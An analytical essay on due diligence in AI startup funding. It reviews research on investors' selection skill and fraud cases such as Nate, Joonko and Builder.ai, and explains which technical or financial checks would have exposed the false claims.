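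Some very large rounds are paid in instalments. This restores part of the protection only if the contract lets the investor withhold the next payment when the technology falls short. Fixed payments only spread the same investment over a longer period.

### How much selection skill there is to lose

If investors can't tell good startups from bad ones even after months of work, they lose little by deciding in days. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) tests whether investors pick startups better than chance, using data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. It compares each investor's real portfolio with 1,000 simulated ones, in which every company is replaced with a random one from the same year, region and industry.

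They measure a startup's success by dividing the size of its next round by the size of its current one. A company that raises $5 million and then $15 million scores 3, and one that raises nothing more within three years scores 0. Each investor's score is the average across their portfolio.

The real portfolios looked very much like the random ones. Investors were no more likely to score highly than random pickers, and the best investors did no better than the luckiest of a similar number of random pickers would have. In a large enough group, some investors will do very well by luck. If 1,024 people each predict ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right.

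Real portfolios were slightly less likely to consist entirely of companies that never raised money again. Knicker and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, partly because a company that becomes profitable and needs no more money also scores 0.

They also warn against concluding that no investor has any skill. The size of a round is a poor measure of returns, and the data don't include how much each investor put into each company. A bigger problem for judging due diligence is that the random portfolios contain only startups that venture investors had already chosen to fund. Suppose all venture firms reject the same 990 of every 1,000 applicants and divide the other ten among themselves at random. No firm would do better than the random portfolios, even though the rejections had kept out hundreds of bad companies. The test shows that investors differ little from one another, but it doesn't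 show that their checks are useless.

Other research on skill is mixed. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that fund managers who do well with one fund tend to do well with the next, which suggests that success isn't all luck. But they mention evidence that better venture firms get lower prices from founders, so some of that persistence may come from reputation rather than judgement. Abuzov cites a study by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf that found almost no relation between experienced investors' opinions of startups and the startups' later performance. In the UK seed fund, by contrast, reviewers' scores predicted how applicants would do, even among those that never reached due diligence.

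These studies are about forecasting, which is only one purpose of due diligence. Nobody can say with much confidence whether an AI startup will be worth $10 billion in 2032, and another month of work may hardly improve the guess. But a competent engineer and a lawyer can usually determine whether its model gives the right answers today and whether it owns its code. An investor with no talent for picking winners could still catch a faked demonstration. Knicker and colleagues' data can't show how often that happens, because a startup that an investor rejects for faking its results never enters that investor's portfolio.

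## Failed and prosecuted AI companies: what investors' technical checks missed

False claims that investors miss are easier to study, because some of them end up in court. Indictments and civil complaints describe what founders told investors, occasionally including their answers during due diligence. But these documents give only the government's side until a founder pleads guilty or a court rules.

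AI companies have let investors down in three ways. Some had technology that did not work. Others reported false business figures, such as customers or revenue they didn't have. A third group built sound products that newer AI models then made much less valuable. A technical test before the investment would mainly catch the first problem.

The times in the table are rough estimates for one competent person who has the founders' cooperation.

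| Company | What investors were told | What was true | Most direct check | Signs of a rushed round | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases without human help | Allegedly, contractors did nearly all the work | System logs and contractor invoices, 1–2 days | None reported; it raised money in 2019, 2020 and 2021 | Founder pleaded not guilty; court conference set for 5 November 2026 |
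| Joonko, recruitment software | Over 100 customers, including global brands | Several of those brands were never customers | Calls to customers the investor picks, 2–3 days | Only the hot market of 2021 | Founder pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence in September 2026 |
| Builder.ai, app-building software | Revenue of $220 million in 2024 | $50–55 million, according to press reports of an audit | Bank records, contracts and supplier bills, 1–3 weeks | None reported | US prosecutors requested records in 2025 |
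| iLearningEngines, a listed software company | A large and growing business | Allegedly, almost all customers and revenue were fake | Customer calls and balances direct from the bank, about a week | None reported | Two executives charged in April 2026 |
| Startups overtaken by newer models | The product did something valuable | It did at the time | Comparison with a general AI model, 1–2 days, repeated later | None reported | No alleged deception |

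### Technology that did not work

Nate promised to complete a purchase at any online shop after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors during due diligence that AI handled everything except a few "edge cases", according to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The indictment alleges that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand.

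Saniger also claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. That figure could have been accurate even if the claim about AI was false, because an order can succeed whether software or a person fills in the form. An investor who tried the app would have learned very little. Nate allegedly prioritized investors' orders to make them go through smoothly, so the app would probably have passed the end-to-end test that Kukuyeva recommends.

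A better test would overload the hidden workers. Suppose ten contractors are free and each purchase takes three minutes. If an investor places 100 orders at once, from accounts the company can't recognise, the last one will go through after half an hour. Software running on rented computers could handle all 100 in about the time it takes to handle one. This test takes an afternoon, but a founder could blame the delays on the shops' websites.

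Records would have been more conclusive. Nate had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called the data a trade secret. Most of the staff didn't know the rate, so interviewing them might not have helped. But the company had to pay its contractors, and bills for hundreds of call-centre workers would have been hard to explain if they handled only edge cases.

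Nate's investors seem to have asked the right question, since Saniger answered it repeatedly, according to the indictment. Another month of due diligence would have helped them only if they had used it to get the records.

Saniger had acquired AI software from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. In June 2021 he sold about $3 million of his own shares during a funding round, according to The D&O Diary (2025), a blog about directors' legal liability. A press report a year later cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

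Saniger has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and a conference was set for November, so a verdict by December was very unlikely. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

KAI, software from the advertising technology company Kubient, was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts. The SEC alleged that Kubient claimed in its stock market offering documents that KAI prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, although KAI had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. An investor could have discovered the problem within days by asking to see KAI's results for one named client and then phoning that client.

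### False business figures

Joonko said it used AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups. Its founder, Ilit Raz, pleaded guilty to securities fraud, according to *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* (The Jerusalem Post, September 2026). She was still awaiting sentence on 14 September, according to *זיוף מסמכי בנק* (גלעד, 2026). The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

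Raz told investors that Joonko's customers included a credit card company, a sportswear brand, an online travel company and a luxury fashion brand. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Ilit Raz*, none of them was ever a customer. The SEC's complaint also alleges that she gave investors fabricated testimonials.

A few phone calls to listed customers could have exposed this, provided the investor chose which ones to call. Suppose a startup lists 100 customers and 40 are fake. An investor who picks five at random has a 93% chance of including at least one fake. If only ten are fake, the chance falls to 42%, so the investor should start with the famous names that make the startup look impressive. If the founder picks the five, the chance is probably close to zero. The investor should also find the phone numbers independently, since the founder could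 supply false ones.

A technical review might have missed the fraud. The indictment concerns customers and revenue, not whether Joonko's software worked. According to the law firm BCLP, the SEC's civil complaint also quoted Joonko's claim that its matching was "automated from end to end", but Raz's guilty plea doesn't establish whether that claim was true.

The fraud came out in 2023, when one investor became suspicious and asked for bank statements. On 3 April, Raz emailed a forged statement showing an average balance of over $5 million, millions more than the real figure. Five days later she sent purchase orders, many of them fictitious and with forged signatures. According to BCLP, board members began to investigate after she refused investors access to company documents, and she eventually admitted lying. By 25 June the board was publicly accusing her of fraud, according to headlines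 from the Israeli business site CTech. If Raz had agreed, investors could have got the balance directly from the bank in perhaps an hour, and a refusal would also have been informative.

Builder.ai, a London company, promised to make building an app "as easy as ordering pizza" and raised more than $500 million from backers including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to TechInformed. It collapsed in May 2025. The evidence about its revenue is better than the evidence for the best-known story about the company, that its AI was really a large team of engineers in India. The technology site TechSpot describes engineers who coded customers' apps by hand, timed their updates to British office hours and were told to imitate an AI's replies.

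TechSpot has at least one important date wrong. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) is dated 31 May and describes a company that had already announced plans for bankruptcy. TechSpot writes that Bloomberg exposed the scheme in April 2025 and that this hastened Builder.ai's downfall. Some engineers may well have hidden their part in the work, which would have made Builder.ai an outsourcing firm with a misleading sales pitch, but such a firm can survive if its customers pay.

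Builder.ai had far fewer paying customers than it had claimed. According to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*, the company's investors installed a new chief executive in February 2025 and brought in an independent auditor, who found about $50 million of revenue for 2024. TechInformed puts the figure at $55 million, a quarter of the earlier $220 million, and reports a similar correction for 2023. Lenders then declared a default.

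Part of the gap may have come from round-tripping, in which two companies bill each other for similar amounts. Documents seen by Bloomberg show that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company, did this between 2021 and 2024, and people with direct knowledge said Builder.ai used it to inflate its sales. If a company with $55 million of real sales and a partner each bill the other $20 million, the company's reported revenue rises to $75 million but its bank balance doesn't change.

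Calling the partner wouldn't expose this, because the partner would confirm that it was a customer. The investor needs to compare the startup's largest customers with its largest suppliers. Finding the overlap takes half a day if the same name is on both lists, but it could take weeks if the money goes through other companies.

Existing shareholders had no obvious advantage in this case. The alleged billing began in 2021, but it was 2025 before a new chief executive and an outside auditor established the true revenue, which took them about three months. This weakens the argument that an investor who already owns shares can safely decide in a day.

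Investors also had an early public warning about the technology. Manthan, an anonymous post-mortem, claims that a critical press report failed to stop the next $400 million of investment, because investors dismissed it as a smear or a passing phase. It doesn't explain how it knows what they thought. If it is right, they had plenty of time to look into the criticism, so a short deadline can't explain why they missed the problem. (Nate's critical article appeared in June 2022, when money was getting scarce, which may be why it did more damage.)

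In May 2025, US prosecutors requested Builder.ai's accounting policies and customer list, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). The request isn't an accusation, and the account of the company's revenue is based on the auditor's work and press reports, not a court finding.

The main new AI case of 2026 also concerns allegedly false business figures. Prosecutors charged two executives of iLearningEngines, a listed company once worth $1.5 billion, with faking "virtually all its customer relationships and revenues" since January 2019, according to Futurism. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes that the allegations describe conventional accounting fraud, although the Justice Department's press release framed the case around AI. Investors in a listed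 company can study its published accounts for as long as they like, so if the allegations are true, they missed the fraud for some reason other than lack of time.

The US Department of Justice alleges that the founder of SKAEL, which raised over $40 million, misled investors about its annual recurring revenue (*Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*). The founder of a supposed AI video analysis company received two and a half years in prison after lying about revenue and past investments (Ruscoe, 2025, *Purported AI Co. Founder Gets 2½ Years For Fraud*). His victims included a venture fund and a university endowment.

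Including GameOn, where prosecutors allege forged accounts, this section covers eight AI companies. The alleged lies were mainly about the technology at only two of them, Nate and Kubient. Investors who hired an engineer but didn't check the bank records would have missed the alleged lies at the other six.

That ratio probably understates how often AI startups exaggerate their technology. Prosecutors can easily prove that a bank statement is forged, but a claim like "our model understands contracts" is too vague to disprove. A founder who reports the best of ten test runs may mislead investors just as badly as one who invents a customer, but is much less likely to be prosecuted.

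### Sound products overtaken by newer models

An investor can also verify everything and still lose money because AI improves. In August, Garfinkle asked investors how many of their 2023 and 2024 deals now looked like mistakes (*Portfolio review takes on a new urgency for VCs*, 2026). Kamran Ansari of Kapital Ventures estimated that 10–20% of his portfolio felt very vulnerable, on top of the failures a venture investor normally expects. Another early-stage investor, speaking anonymously, put the share threatened by new AI models at about 10%.

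In a portfolio of 40 companies, 10–20% would be four to eight companies in extra danger. The percentages are two investors' impressions, and a company that seems vulnerable may still survive. Ansari's example was Perplexity, an AI search company that investors once competed to fund. He no longer considers it special, because Google's AI search has become good enough. His opinion of the product doesn't suggest that Perplexity misled anybody.

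Lily Lyman of Underscore VC told Garfinkle that models such as Claude can now do so much that some startups' original products have lost much of their value. A technical review in 2024 would have found that such a product worked, but the investor needed to know how much better it was than a general model with a few written instructions, and how quickly that lead was shrinking.

Suppose the startup's product gets 90% of a set of customer requests right and the general model gets 84%. If the best general model a year earlier got 70%, general models are improving by 14 percentage points a year and would catch up in about five months. Progress won't be that steady, but such a small lead should worry anyone paying for five years of growth. Given a good set of requests, an engineer could run the comparison in a day or two, so it fits into all but the fastest rounds.

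Ansari thinks businesses with regulated licences or hard-to-obtain proprietary data are somewhat insulated, while everything else feels exposed. A lawyer can find out in a few days whether a startup has the licence or exclusive rights to the data. But an investor in early 2024 could not have found out which models would come out in 2026, and taking three months to decide would not have helped much.

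### Whether haste was to blame

The published accounts of Nate, Joonko, Builder.ai and iLearningEngines don't describe rival bidders or short deadlines. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't rush, because prosecutors have little reason to mention investors' carelessness, which is generally no defence to criminal fraud.

The funding dates offer a little evidence about whether investors' haste mattered. Bloomberg Tax's *App CEO Lured $42 Million From Investors With Bogus AI, SEC Says* (2025) says Nate raised money in 2019, 2020 and 2021, so several sets of investors could have caught the alleged lie, two of them before the rush of 2021. Nate's June 2021 round and Joonko's Series A both took place in a quarter when, according to Fu and Taylor's phone data, investors were spending unusually little time with startups. But honest startups also raised money under those conditions that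 quarter.

Press announcements are a poor guide to how fast Joonko's rounds were, because they suggest investors had about three more months to check the company than they did. The indictment dates the Series A to 1 June 2021 and the Series B to 2 June 2022. CTech reported them on 10 August 2021 and 13 September 2022, ten and nearly fifteen weeks later. (CTech also reported $25 million for the Series B, while the indictment gives about $17 million.)

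Insight Partners led that Series B within a few months of withdrawing from Duplo in spring 2022 because of its reference checks. The firm may have checked Joonko less, or Raz may have been better at deceiving it, but it isn't clear from the charges which.

The clearest link between haste and a bad outcome comes from cases that were not prosecuted. SaaStr describes three seed rounds within a year after which founders kept much or all of the money. Investors had used SAFEs, contracts under which they pay now and receive shares only in a later priced round. In the largest deal, worth over $5 million, investors moved fast and assumed that someone else had called the founders' previous investors. In a $4 million deal, they checked only one founder, who was the one who kept none of the money. The third raised more than $2 million in small cheques with no lead investor, and apparently nobody made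 any reference calls.

SaaStr estimates that proper reference checks on a round of $2 million to $5 million take three to five hours. Even a round that closes in two days leaves time for that, so fear of losing the deal can't fully explain why investors skipped the checks. Reliance on other investors explains it better, particularly in the round with no lead.

Still, these are one investor's accounts of unnamed companies that he didn't invest in. He also accepts that references might not have helped, because previous investors may praise a founder to protect their own shares, and a founder who steals investors' money may never have done it before.

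### Late prosecutions

AI washing cases began with small penalties. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed AI capabilities they didn't have. Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler write in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* that the Joonko charges, which followed in June, extended the SEC's campaign to private companies. Leiva (2025) writes that the April 2025 case against Nate's founder was the first under the second Trump administration.

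Quinn Emanuel sees the AI cases as ordinary fraud law applied to a new product. It compares them with Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most of its samples on modified commercial machines. Private lawsuits have also increased, with shareholders filing seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The threat of prosecution may deter some founders, but the reward for exaggerating comes immediately. Nisli (2026) argues that the AI label has become a pricing mechanism, so the more a startup overstates what its technology can do, the higher its valuation climbs. Punishment comes years later, if at all. Prosecutors charged Raz three years after Joonko's Series A, and she pleaded guilty more than two years after that. In Nate's case, the charges came about six years after the first disputed fundraising.

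With similar delays, frauds in the AI rounds of 2025 and 2026 would reach the courts between 2028 and 2032. Most current cases concern money raised before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For example, prosecutors charged the founder of Invenia in September 2025 with lying to investors between 2020 and 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former CEO Of Canadian AI Company Charged With Investment Fraud Scheme*. Court records therefore provide almost no evidence yet on whether the much faster rounds of the current boom contain more fraud.

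### The missing comparison group

These companies are all known because something went wrong. If four in ten prosecuted startups had closed a round within two weeks, that share would need to be compared with the share among all startups. It would be worryingly high if only one in ten startups raised money that quickly, but reassuringly low if half did. Court records omit fast deals that turned out well and frauds that careful investors spotted and quietly declined to fund.

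Determined fraud can also get past a long check, as FTX's investors discovered. At GameOn, the founder and an accomplice allegedly forged audits and bank statements and used the names of at least seven real people without permission, according to Kowatek's *Couple allegedly tricked AI investors into funding wedding, houses*, an apparent repost of a news report. The accomplice worked at a venture capital firm and allegedly stole some of its documents for the scheme. Spending more time reading forged papers would not have helped investors.

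Written references have the same weakness. Gökçe Güven, the founder of Kalder, a technology startup that raised $7 million in a seed round, has admitted securities fraud. The US Department of Justice says that letters supporting her visa application appeared to come from business executives, but that she had signed them herself. Her sentencing was due on 17 September 2026.

To find out whether speed makes such failures more likely, researchers would have to start with every AI startup that raised, say, a Series A in a given year, before anyone knew how it would turn out. They would record the days between each startup's first meeting with the lead investor and the term sheet, the number of competing offers and the checks the lead investor made. Then they would follow the startups for at least five years and count the three kinds of failure separately. They would need to compare fast and slow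 rounds at companies of similar valuation, industry and age, because young startups are riskier however long investors spend checking them.

The study would have to be large, because proven deception is rare. Suppose 2% of startups with slow rounds turn out to have seriously misled investors, compared with 4% of those with fast rounds. Researchers would need about 1,100 startups in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. The US had more than 6,800 AI deals in 2025, so researchers could probably find enough startups by combining several years and funding stages.

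Even then, the count would miss undiscovered frauds. Investors who skip checks before a deal may also ask fewer questions afterwards, which would make their companies look more honest than they are. Popular companies attract more journalists, who would expose more of their frauds and so bias the count in the opposite direction. An independent audit of a random sample from both groups would avoid both biases, but founders would have to agree to it, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to agree.
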